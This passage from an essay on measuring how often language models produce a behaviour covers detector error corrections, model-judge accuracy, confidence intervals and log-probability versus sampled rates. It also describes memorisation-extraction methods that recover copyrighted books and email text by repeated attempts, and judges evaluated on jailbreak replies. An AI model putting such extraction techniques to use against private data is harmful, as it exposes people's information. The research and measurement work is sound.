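If prompts cost nothing, one reply per prompt gives the most precise rate for a given number of replies. Good prompts usually do cost something. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the best number of replies per prompt, which in terms of ρ is

√[ (1 − ρ)/ρ × (cost of a prompt / cost of a reply) ]

If the correlation is 0.3 and a prompt costs ten times as much as a reply, the formula gives about five replies per prompt. To estimate the correlation, she needs at least two replies to some of the prompts.

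*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) gives similar advice based on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. Differences between questions produced most of the variance, so the best plan was to add questions first. Once all the questions were in use, rewording them reduced the error further, eventually to half that of a plan that used one wording throughout.

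A researcher can also sample more replies for the prompts where the outcome is least certain. If a model always or never uses the marker word on some prompt, a few replies are enough to show it. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) notes that finding the uncertain prompts uses part of the same budget. The gain can still be worthwhile. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) divided a fixed budget between tasks and repeats on a coding benchmark and got a median interval 30.6% narrower than with uniform random sampling.

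### Detector errors

Even a perfect sample can give the wrong rate if the detector makes mistakes. A detector's *sensitivity* is the share of replies with the behaviour that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of replies without the behaviour that it does not flag.

Suppose that 1% of replies show the behaviour, and that the detector has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity. In 10,000 replies it would produce these counts on average:

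| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour present | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Behaviour absent | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The observed rate is 2.9%, almost three times the true rate, and more than two-thirds of the flagged replies are false alarms. A model that never showed the behaviour would still have an observed rate of 2%. Sampling more replies would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

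Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0088/0.88, which gives back the true 1%.

To use the formula, the researcher has to estimate the detector's sensitivity and specificity from human labels. She draws a sample of replies from the same models and prompts as her study. At least two people label each reply according to the written definition, without seeing the detector's label. She checks how often they agree, settles the disagreements, and compares the final labels with the detector's. She should also read the detector's mistakes, as researchers have done for programs that extract answers or spot pronouns. If she changes the detector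 as a result, she needs to test it on newly labelled replies, because it will seem more accurate than it is on the replies she used to improve it.

The detector's sensitivity is harder to estimate when the behaviour is rare. At a true rate of 1%, a random sample of 300 replies would contain only about three examples, which is far too few. The evaluator can add examples from elsewhere, perhaps by instructing a model to show the behaviour, but those may be easier to detect.

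The correction also adds uncertainty. Suppose she estimated the specificity from 200 labelled replies without the behaviour and the sensitivity from 200 with it. After 10,000 judged replies, Lee and colleagues' method would give a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 3%. Nearly all of this width comes from uncertainty about the specificity, so she should label mostly replies without the behaviour. Their rule for dividing the labels would give about fifteen of these for every reply with the behaviour.

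Lee and colleagues also give a formula for when a corrected judge produces a more precise estimate than a plain count using the same human labels. If the true rate is 1% and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be just over 99%. For a rare behaviour, it is often better to have people read every flagged reply. In the example, they would read 288 replies and confirm 90. This removes the false alarms but doesn't recover the ten replies the judge missed, so the resulting rate of 0.9% is slightly too low.

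### How accurate are model judges?

A one-line program can detect the marker word. To detect something like flattery or dangerous advice, researchers usually use another language model to judge each reply. Recent checks of these judgments against human labels have given mixed results.

Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026), in *UDHRBench*, asked four chatbots questions about human rights and had people label whether each answer was consistent with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They then gave the same answers to four model judges. The sensitivity and specificity below follow from their counts, taking a violation as the behaviour:

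| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82% | 91% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 79% | 93% |
| Fanar-C-2-27B | 26% | 99% |

The first three judges agree fairly well with people, but they would be poor detectors of rare violations. If GPT-4o-mini kept the same accuracy on a model with a true rate of 1%, the measured rate would be about 12%.

These figures also leave out the hardest cases. Raad and colleagues excluded more than 700 answers that people had labelled as partly consistent with the Declaration. When they gave these answers to the judges separately, GPT-4o-mini classified 62% as violations and Fanar, a Qatari model, classified 9% as violations. Fanar also returned no verdict on about a third of the main set because its safety filter blocked the request. The filter blocked about 60% of the answers that people had labelled as violations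 but only about 20% of the others, so ignoring the missing verdicts makes Fanar look better than it was.

Stronger models may judge better. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two replies is better. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest to the accuracy at which a corrected judge beats a plain human count, but none of the seven reached it. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini did reach that point on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. How well a judge does depends heavily on what it judges. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at spotting explicit harm such as violence. Different judges also often disagreed about the same input.

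*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most pessimistic result. On average, the four safety judges it tested did little better than chance on replies to harmful requests, many of which used tricks to get around a model's safeguards. However, the sample contained only replies that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, which excluded most of the easy cases, such as plain refusals. The result therefore doesn't show how accurate the judges would be on all replies. A more useful finding for other studies is that the same judge's accuracy varied with the model that wrote the replies. Judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, so adding a second judge can't replace human labels.

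Detector errors also affect comparisons between models. If the detector has the same error rates on both models, the observed difference is smaller than the real one but has the same direction. With the detector from the example, true rates of 5% and 10% would appear as 6.4% and 10.8%. If fine-tuning gives a model a new style that lowers the detector's specificity from 98% to 95%, while the true rate stays at 1%, the observed rate would roughly double from 2.9% to 5.9% with no change in the behaviour. The correction formula works when the behaviour is more common in one set of replies than another, but it needs a separate specificity for each model if the detector's errors differ between them.

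Reading the judge's mistakes can show when this is likely. *SARSteer* (2025), which presents a method for getting models that accept audio to refuse harmful requests, compares a judge's labels with human labels on 500 replies. The judge wrongly flagged 43 safe replies and missed three unsafe ones. In all 43, the model had refused and then added something harmless on the same subject, such as advice on prevention. This judge would therefore make a model trained to explain its refusals look more dangerous than one that refused curtly.

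### Refusals, empty replies and cut-off replies

The emission rate is a fraction, so the researcher has to decide what belongs in the denominator, which she can usually do based on the claim she is testing. When she is measuring how often replies open with the marker word, a refusal counts like any other reply. An empty reply counts as one without the marker word if users would receive it, but if her own connection failed, she should rerun the request. A reply cut off at the length limit counts as normal because it still has an opening. If she were measuring a phrase at the *end* of replies, she couldn't judge a cut-off reply and would need a higher limit.

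The choice of denominator can change which model looks better. In the study by Raad and colleagues, people labelled 126 of ChatGPT's 1,124 answers as violations, along with 115 of Fanar's. But 140 of Fanar's responses were refusals or other non-answers, compared with one of ChatGPT's. Fanar therefore has the lower rate over all responses (10.2% versus 11.2%) but the higher rate among answers (11.7% versus 11.2%). Both gaps are small enough to be chance. Both denominators are valid, since the rate over all responses measures how often a user meets a violation and the rate among answers measures how often an answer contains one.

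Zhou and colleagues counted a response with no usable code as a failure, because the model had failed to produce any. But when all five of one model's requests on a problem returned nothing, they dropped that problem for every model to keep the comparison fair. If a researcher can't tell why replies are missing, she can report the rate both ways, counting none of them as hits and then all of them. If 80 out of 1,000 replies show the behaviour and she can't judge 50 of the rest, the rate is between 8% and 13%.

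### Reporting the interval

The textbook 95% interval for a rate is the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It works badly for rare behaviours. After 3 hits in 300 replies, it runs from −0.1% to 2.1%, even though a rate can't be negative. After zero hits it has no width, which would be right only if the researcher had proved that the behaviour never happens.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several intervals on simulated data with a known true rate. With 100 independent results, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer results. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval based on the Beta distribution. Common statistical software can calculate both. For 3 hits in 300, the Wilson interval is 0.3% to 2.9%. For zero hits in 300, it is 0 to 1.3%, slightly above the earlier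 limit of 1% because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

These intervals assume independent replies. When there are several replies per prompt, the researcher needs the clustered standard error, which is unreliable when she has few prompts. Bowyer and colleagues found that it gave inaccurate intervals in small samples. Qiu tested a related method, which estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole templates. With ten templates, its 95% intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time. Qiu got better results by estimating the correlation from other questions and widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect, which raised the figure to between 93% and 98%. A researcher with only ten prompts could use the same method if she has earlier results on similar prompts, but otherwise she needs more prompts.

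The evaluator should report the rate and its uncertainty interval, along with the number of prompts and replies, the decoding settings, the detector's sensitivity and specificity, and the number of replies she left out.

### What counting costs and misses

Counting gets expensive as the behaviour gets rarer. To estimate a rate to within a fifth of its value, such as 10% plus or minus 2 points, a researcher needs roughly this many independent replies:

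| True rate | Replies needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 860 |
| 1% | 9,500 |
| 0.1% | 96,000 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many replies. For the marker word, she can stop each reply after the first word, which saves most of the computation. But if a behaviour might appear anywhere in a reply, she has to generate every reply in full and pay for a judge to read it.

A count of practical size will also usually miss changes between very low rates. Suppose fine-tuning raises the chance of the marker word from one in a million to one in ten thousand. This is a hundredfold increase, but 300 replies from the fine-tuned model would still contain no marker words 97% of the time. Changes between very high rates are hard to detect for the same reason. If the chance rises from 99.9% to 99.99%, replies *without* the marker word become ten times rarer, yet in both cases the most likely result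 is that all 300 replies contain it. Other methods exist for rates too low to count.

Greedy decoding raises the smallest detectable probability much further. If a model's probability of opening with the marker word rose from 0.0001 to 0.4 on every prompt, the count would stay at zero as long as some other word remained more probable.

Whether these hidden changes matter depends on the claim. Someone who wants to know what a few hundred users will see can ignore a one-in-ten-thousand chance of the marker word. At that rate, a company that serves a billion replies would produce the word about 100,000 times. A researcher who wants to know whether training changed the model at all may care about the change even if no user sees the word. She can detect changes this small with log-probabilities, but only for the text she chose to score.

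## What a log-probability says about what a model will write

The formula that links log-probabilities to emission rates is a sum. For one prompt,

emission probability = Σ P(reply | prompt), summed over every reply that shows the behaviour

Scoring one text measures one term of this sum, and that term may make up all of the total or almost none of it.

### When one score is enough

Suppose the behaviour is that a reply begins with the marker word. Its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all replies that begin that way. Once the model has written the marker word, the probabilities of everything that could follow, including the stop token, add up to 1. The sum therefore equals P(marker word | prompt), which the researcher can read from the model's probabilities for the first token. Similarly, the chance that a reply begins with a given string of tokens is e raised to the power of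 that string's log-probability, as long as the sampler runs at temperature 1 with no cut-off.

For a one-token answer, the log-probability makes sampling unnecessary. If the answer's probability is 0.1, an estimate from 100 sampled replies has a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or 3 percentage points. Reading the probability directly takes one run of the model and has no sampling error.

Miller recommends next-token probabilities for this reason. In an example where the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, using these probabilities cuts the variance of the average score by two-thirds, compared with grading one sampled answer per question. The remaining third comes from differences between the questions, and only more questions can reduce it. Next-token probabilities from one run per prompt are as precise as averaging over unlimited sampled replies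 to each prompt.

The method works only if the model answers straight away. If it writes out its reasoning first, the probability of each answer depends on that reasoning, and one run can't cover all the reasoning the model might have written.

The researcher also has to add up the probabilities of all the versions of the marker word that fit her definition of the habit. The definition allows upper or lower case and ignores spaces, and each version is a different token or string of tokens. If the versions have probabilities of 0.07, 0.02 and 0.01, the total is 0.10.

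A string's probability can also include the probability of longer answers that begin with it. Suppose a model writes one digit per token and answers "20" 30% of the time and "2" 10% of the time. The token "2" then has a probability of 0.4, four times the probability of the answer "2". *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (Marques, Cesar and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit that fine-tunes small models on sums, some of them deliberately wrong. The toolkit scores each number together with the line break that ends the answer, which would give the correct 0.1 in this example.

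If the behaviour is that a reply *contains* the marker word, the probability of opening with the word is only a lower bound on the emission probability. For example, the word might open 10% of replies and first appear later in another 15%, making the emission probability 25%. But that 15% is spread over all the different texts that could come before the word.

A lower bound can still be useful. If one harmful sentence has a 1% chance of opening the reply, then at least 1% of replies to that prompt are harmful. But if its chance is one in a billion, the researcher still doesn't know how often the model writes something harmful using different words.

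### Text that the researcher supplies

When a researcher uses teacher forcing to score a word in the middle of a reply, the result is conditional on the words she supplied before it. To get the chance that the model writes the whole thing, she has to multiply:

P(prefix, then word | prompt) = P(prefix | prompt) × P(word | prompt, prefix)

For example, an evaluator might want to know whether a model recommends a certain brand of kettle. She supplies the opening "The best one is" and finds that the brand's name comes next with a probability of 0.8. If the model begins only 1% of its replies that way, it names the brand right after that opening in 0.8% of replies. It may also recommend the brand in replies that begin differently, but she hasn't measured those.

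Supplying the correct text also hides the consequences of the model's own mistakes. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) tested Pythia 12B, an open model with public training data, on a passage from that data. They gave the model the first 50 tokens and checked its predictions for the next 50. Under teacher forcing, with the correct text supplied at each step, the model's first choice was right for 49 of the 50 tokens. The exception was the 37th, where the right token came second. Greedy decoding never reproduces the passage, because the model writes the wrong token at that point and the rest of its output diverges. Researchers who use teacher forcing to test whether they have changed a fact in a model could likewise miss errors that alter what the model writes.

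### Other wordings

Most behaviours can take many forms. Suppose a model flatters the user in 5% of its replies, and 1% of all its replies begin with one particular compliment. After more training, it flatters the user in 20% of its replies, but only 0.2% of all its replies begin with that compliment. The emission rate of flattery has quadrupled, while the log-probability of the compliment has fallen by 1.6 nats.

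A model can be much more likely to write a close variant of a text than the exact text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, gave Llama 1 13B, an early open model from Meta, the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The exact continuation had a probability of 14.3%. Two slightly different continuations had probabilities of 14.8% and 6.7%, so the chance of an exact or near-exact copy was at least 35.8%. In some other cases, the exact text had a probability of zero, while the near-exact versions had a combined probability of more than 85%.

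There are too many versions to fix this by scoring each one and adding up the results. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion texts differ from a 50-token passage in at most two places. Cooper and colleagues look for the most probable versions with a form of *beam search*, which extends several texts at once and keeps only the most probable (20, in their case) after each token. They then add up the probabilities of the texts that are close enough to the original. The total is a lower bound because the search misses some versions.

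The near-exact copies of one passage had a total probability of about 1%. This method found 89% of that total using roughly as much computation as generating 20 samples, which would usually contain no copy. By the paper's estimate, reliably measuring a total of 0.1% by sampling would take about 100,000 samples.

The search succeeds because near-exact copies resemble one original, and a model that has memorised that original assigns it a very high probability. Flattering replies have no such original. For behaviours like flattery, it is usually more practical to generate replies and use a detector to count those that show the behaviour than to try to list the wordings.

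### Decoding settings

The formula needs the probabilities that the sampler actually uses, and raw log-probabilities match those only at temperature 1 with no cut-off.

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the marker word opens either every reply or none. In the earlier table, it never appeared. Suppose fine-tuning changes the probabilities to 0.36 for the marker word, 0.34 for "The" and 0.30 for "Sure". The marker word would then open every reply under greedy decoding, but only about a third of them under sampling.

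With longer texts, greedy decoding can miss the most probable one. Say the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. The best continuation after A has a probability of 0.3, and the best one after B has 0.9. The text that starts with B is twice as probable (0.36 against 0.18), but greedy decoding has already chosen A. The passage that Pythia 12B failed to reproduce was likewise more probable as a whole than the text that greedy decoding produced, and sampling from the top 40 tokens would reproduce it 16.2% of the time.

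Top-k sampling can set a text's probability to zero. For example, a 50-token text might have 49 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each and one token with a probability of 0.001 that ranks 41st. Without a cut-off, the text's probability is about 0.00008, a log-probability of −9.4 nats. With k = 40, sampling excludes the 41st-ranked token, so the model can never write the text.

The rescaling that follows a cut-off can also make a text *more* probable. If the top 40 tokens hold 95% of the probability at every step, and a text uses only those tokens, the probability of each of its tokens rises by a factor of 1/0.95. Over 50 tokens, this makes the text 13 times as probable.

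The researcher can correct for the decoding settings if she has the model's scores for the whole vocabulary. At each position, she applies the settings to the scores before looking up the probability of the next token in her text. This needs no extra runs of the model, but companies with closed models usually don't provide the full scores.

### Length, averages and candidate sets

Long texts have low probabilities even when each token is likely. If every token has a probability of 90%, a text of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.5%, and one of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.003%.

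To compare texts of different lengths, researchers often divide the log-probability by the number of tokens. If every token has probability 0.9, a five-token text and a fifty-token text get the same score, though the model would write the first 59% of the time and the second 0.5% of the time. Marques and colleagues used such an average in the first version of their toolkit, but replaced it as their main measure because it isn't the probability of any event.

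Averaging log-probabilities over prompts can also mislead, because the emission rate estimates an average of probabilities, which can move in the opposite direction. Suppose fine-tuning raises the marker word's probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand on three prompts, and lowers it from 0.9 to 0.3 on a fourth. The average log-probability rises by 3.2 nats, while the average emission probability falls from 22.5% to 7.5%. To estimate an emission rate, a researcher should convert each log-probability to a probability before averaging.

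Some studies score a few candidate answers and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1. If one word has a probability of 0.002 and another has 0.001, rescaling gives the first word 67%, though only 0.3% of replies contain either word. The result also depends on which candidates are chosen. Adding a third word with a probability of 0.007 would cut the first word's share to 20%, even though the model is the same.

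Marques and colleagues score every model against the same 35 candidates, the numbers from 2 to 36, so that the shares are comparable. The shares can show which of these candidates a model is most likely to give, but the original probabilities are needed to tell how often it gives any of them.

### When the exact words are the construct

Some claims are about one particular text, such as how likely a model is to reproduce a phone number or a page of a novel it has memorised. Scoring that text measures this likelihood directly, as long as the researcher applies the right decoding settings.

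The usual test for memorisation splits a passage from the training data into a prefix and a suffix, gives the model the prefix, and checks whether greedy decoding produces the exact suffix. The result is a yes or a no. Hayes and colleagues calculate a probability instead. They feed the passage to the model, apply the decoding settings at each position and multiply the probabilities of the suffix tokens. If the result is p, the chance of getting the suffix at least once in n independent attempts is

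1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

because (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that every attempt fails. At p = 16.2%, as with the Pythia passage, the first success takes about six attempts on average, and 13 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one. At p = 0.1%, the chance is 63% after 1,000 attempts and 95% after 3,000. This matters for something like a credit card number, since a thief can try many times and check each result elsewhere.

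Hayes and colleagues tested the calculation on 250 Wikipedia passages by generating 1,000 continuations, and the observed extraction rates matched the calculated probabilities. They then applied it to 10,000 passages from a collection of Enron company emails in Pythia's training data. Greedy decoding reproduced 1.3% of the suffixes with Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% with Pythia 12B. With top-40 sampling and enough attempts, the figures rose to 9.04% and 16.07%.

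Greedy decoding can also overstate the risk of extraction when someone makes only a few attempts. With Pythia 2.8B, the share of passages with at least an even chance of extraction reached the greedy rate only after more than 17 attempts. The decoding method also changed which of two similarly sized models looked worse. Pythia 1B reproduced more passages than GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding, but GPT-Neo had the higher extraction rate under sampling for any given number of attempts.

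A model might produce a passage by luck if given enough attempts. To check this, they ran the same calculation on 10,000 emails from a different collection, which the model hadn't seen in training. Within 500,000 attempts, 0.3% of these emails had a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the Enron passages. The two collections differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't perfect, but a gap this large is hard to explain without memorisation.

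### Memorised books

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 200 books and 14 models. They took a 100-token passage starting at every tenth character of each book, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. A single run on each passage gave the probability that the model would continue the first 50 tokens with exactly the next 50, using top-40 sampling at temperature 1. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token.

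They tested this threshold on books that the models couldn't have memorised. In a novel published in 2025, after the training data for Llama 3.1 ended, only the copyright notice and some popular quotations had a probability of one in a quadrillion or higher. The threshold is therefore very cautious, and the study probably undercounts memorisation.

Most of the models had memorised very little of most of the books, with some large exceptions. The table compares the first Harry Potter book with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta. It gives the share of each book's text that lies within a suffix the model would reproduce with at least the stated probability.

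| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

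An average over all books would hide how much memorisation varies between them. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, the study's collection of nearly 200,000 books, but almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. Copyright cases usually concern particular works, so an average over the whole collection is the wrong measure for them.

The results also depend on how much text the researcher supplies. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, lengthening the prefix from 50 to 800 tokens raised the share extracted from Llama 3.1 70B from about 12.5% to nearly 80%. A reader without the book couldn't supply these prefixes. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would realistically copy a book this way, since they would need half the book to extract the other half. The probabilities are strong evidence that the model has stored the text. Estimating how often ordinary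 users receive it would also require knowing how often those users type a suitable prefix.

Whether a model can keep going from its own output is a separate question that requires generating text. Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and let it continue with beam search. When the model stopped at the end of a chapter, they inserted the next chapter heading. The result was a nearly exact copy of the first Harry Potter book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They describe this as an extreme case that doesn't represent most of the books they tested.

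The method suits models that simply continue a text, and both studies tested only such models. A chatbot that receives half a paragraph might reply with a comment or a clarifying question instead of continuing it. A text could therefore be stored in the model and still have a low probability as the chatbot's reply.

### Repeating a failed call

A researcher can use the same run that produces a text's log-probability to check whether greedy decoding would write exactly that text. It would if every token in the text was the model's most probable next token at that position, and otherwise it would not.

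*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) uses this check to study agents, which are programs that let a language model act by calling software tools. When a call fails, the program usually adds the call and its error message to the transcript and asks the model to continue. The error message should make the model less likely to repeat the call. To test this, Gumaan scored the same failed call before and after the failure entered the transcript, using six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters.

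Failure made the call *more* probable in every model, by an average of 17.4 nats. Gumaan also rescaled the call's probability within a set of four candidates, and checked whether greedy decoding would repeat the call exactly. The results after the failure were as follows:

| Model | Rise in log-probability (nats) | Share among four candidates | Exact greedy repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 23.9 | 88% | 43% |
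| Qwen3-0.6B | 21.5 | 30% | 0% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 18.6 | 75% | 41% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 13.9 | 48% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 13.9 | 60% | 3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 12.4 | 25% | 0% |

On average, the failed call had a 54% share among the candidates, but greedy decoding repeated it 19% of the time. Qwen3-0.6B had the second-largest rise in log-probability but never repeated the call. SmolLM2-1.7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B had the same rise, but one repeated the call nine times as often as the other.

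These numbers are compatible because a rise in log-probability multiplies the starting probability, which may be tiny. A rise of 17.4 nats makes a text about 35 million times more probable. If the text starts at one in a trillion, it ends at about one in 28,000, and the model will still almost always write something else.

The choice of text matters as well. Gumaan made the failed calls by altering correct ones, for instance by leaving out an argument, so that every model would face the same mistakes. The mistakes were plausible, but greedy decoding produced none of these calls in any of the models before the failure entered the transcript.

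As a remedy, some programs delete a failed call from the transcript and let the model try again. In the scoring experiment, this looks like a perfect solution because it restores the transcript from before the failure, where the rate of exact repeats was 0%. Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B work through 24 tasks freely under greedy decoding. Exact repeats of earlier failures made up 31% of its failed actions with the standard transcript and 80% with deletion. The model was now making its own mistakes, and when the program restored the transcript that had led to a mistake, greedy decoding usually produced the same mistake again.

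## One experiment scored both ways

Suppose the researcher takes both measurements on every model she trains. The numbers below for the marker word are invented. They are for sampling at temperature 1 with no cut-off and a marker word that is a single token, so its probability as the first token is the chance that a reply opens with it. Even under these conditions, the two measures can support different conclusions when the marker word is very rare, varies in probability between prompts, moves to another place in the reply, or appears almost every time.

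### When the marker word is very rare

Before fine-tuning, the marker word has a log-probability of −18 nats as the first word of a reply to any ordinary prompt. Fine-tuning raises this to −9. The researcher also generates 1,000 replies from each version of the model.

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability as first word | −18 | −9 |
| Probability | 0.000000015 | 0.00012 |
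| Replies that open with the marker word | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 |

A rise of 9 nats multiplies the probability by e⁹, or about 8,100. For comparison, in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), a label in the prompt shifted the log-probability gap between two matched answers by 4 to 14 nats towards the reckless one. Those shifts were measured over complete answers, where small changes can add up over many tokens, so 9 nats on a single token is large.

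The marker word still opens only about one reply in 8,100. A sample of 1,000 replies would contain no marker words 88% of the time, and she would need about 24,000 replies for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

A large rise from a tiny starting probability can leave the behaviour very rare, as with Gumaan's failed calls, so she should report the level as well as the increase. She can write: "Fine-tuning made the marker word about 8,100 times more probable as the first word, but its probability is still only 0.012%, and none of 1,000 replies began with it." She can't write that the habit has spread to ordinary prompts, because she has never seen the model do it there. She also can't write that fine-tuning had no effect on those prompts, because a count of zero only puts an upper limit on the rate.

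### When the probability varies between prompts

Models A and B here resemble the earlier pair but have new numbers. Model A gives the marker word the same probability on each of ten prompts, while Model B gives it a high probability on three and a probability near zero on the other seven. The researcher generates 100 replies to each prompt.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the marker word | 0.1 on all ten prompts | 0.9 on three prompts, 0.0001 on seven |
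| Mean log-probability | −2.3 | −6.5 |
| Mean probability | 10% | 27% |
| Expected marker words in 1,000 replies | 100 | 270 |

Model A is ahead by 4.2 nats on mean log-probability, yet Model B uses the marker word almost three times as often. The reason is that averaging logarithms gives the logarithm of the *geometric* mean, which multiplies the n probabilities together and takes the nth root:

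e^(mean log-probability) = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

The emission rate estimates the *arithmetic* mean, the sum of the probabilities divided by n. The two means are equal when all the probabilities are equal, as they are for Model A. Otherwise the geometric mean is lower. Model B's geometric mean is only 0.15%, because seven tiny probabilities shrink the product.

The mean log-probability can therefore respond strongly to changes no user would notice. If Model B's probability on the seven prompts fell from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred million, the mean log-probability would drop by 6.4 nats, but the emission rate would stay at 27%. If its probability on the other three prompts fell instead from 0.9 to 0.09, the mean log-probability would drop by only 0.7 nats, while the emission rate would fall to 2.7%.

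If the researcher converts each log-probability to a probability before averaging, she gets 10% for Model A and 27% for Model B, which ranks the models the same way the counts do. These averages are exact for the ten prompts but only estimates for a wider population. If the ten prompts are a random sample, the standard error of Model B's 27% is about 14 percentage points, so she can't yet tell which model would use the marker word more on other prompts. She can report that on these ten prompts, Model B opens more replies with the marker word than Model A (27% against 10%), almost all of them on three prompts. Model A's higher mean log-probability doesn't justify a claim that it uses the marker word more.

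Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, found the same kind of reversal in real models. They trained two small models to reason through mathematics problems before answering. One training method rewarded a model whenever its sampled answer was correct, and another rewarded it according to the log-probability of the correct answer. The success rate below is the average probability of the correct answer at temperature 1, and the log-probability is averaged over the tokens of that answer.

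| Model and problem set | Success, rewarded for correct answers | Success, rewarded for log-probability | Log-probability, rewarded for correct answers | Log-probability, rewarded for log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, MATH | 41.4% | 34.7% | −2.63 | −0.79 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, MATH | 55.4% | 44.2% | −2.11 | −0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, DeepScaleR | 28.5% | 18.0% | −2.77 | −0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, DeepScaleR | 38.6% | 25.8% | −3.55 | −0.59 |

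In every row, the model with the higher success rate has the lower log-probability. The two measures can also lead to opposite conclusions about whether training helped. Before training, Qwen had a success rate of 11.0% on DeepScaleR and an average log-probability of −2.57. After training with rewards for correct answers, its success rate had more than tripled, but its average log-probability had fallen to −3.55.

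Kwiatkowski and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the two rewards. Raising the probability of a correct answer from 0 to 0.01 barely increases the expected reward for correct answers, but it greatly increases the log-probability reward. A model trained on log-probability therefore learns to leave some probability on every plausible answer, so sampling picks a wrong answer more often. Under greedy decoding, training on log-probability did about as well as training on correct answers, or slightly better.

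Besides the averaging over problems, the two measures differ because the log-probability is divided by the length of the answer. The figures in the table also use one sampled chain of reasoning per problem, which makes the log-probability look lower than it is. But the order was the same on DeepScaleR with 32 chains per problem, where the log-probabilities were −2.01 and −0.79 for Llama and −2.38 and −0.56 for Qwen.

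### When the marker word moves

The researcher's written definition counts only replies whose first word is the marker word. Suppose further training teaches the model to begin with "Sure" and put the marker word second.

| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Marker word comes first | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| "Sure" comes first | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Marker word comes next, given "Sure" | 0.10 | 0.90 |
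| "Sure", then the marker word | 0.01 | 0.54 |
| Marker word within this opening, in either place | 0.31 | 0.55 |

The first-word log-probability has fallen by 3.4 nats, from −1.2 to −4.6. A detector that follows the written definition also shows that the habit has nearly gone, with a rate of 1%. But if the detector also accepts the marker word after "Sure", it finds the word in about 550 of 1,000 replies, up from 310. The discrepancy comes from the definition, and switching from log-probabilities to counts would not have revealed it unless somebody had read the replies.

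She may report that the marker word now comes first in 1% of replies, down from 30%, but comes first or directly after "Sure" in 55%, up from 31%. She should add that she broadened the definition after seeing the replies, and she may not claim that the model has lost the habit.

Once she knows about "Sure", she can score that opening as well, which gives the full 55% without sampling. But if the next version of the model begins with "Of course", she will have to notice and score that opening too. A detector that searches the whole first sentence would catch all of these.

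A broader detector can also count ordinary uses of a word. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a real habit of this kind, in which its models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. When OpenAI searched its training data for more creature words, it found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the habit, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

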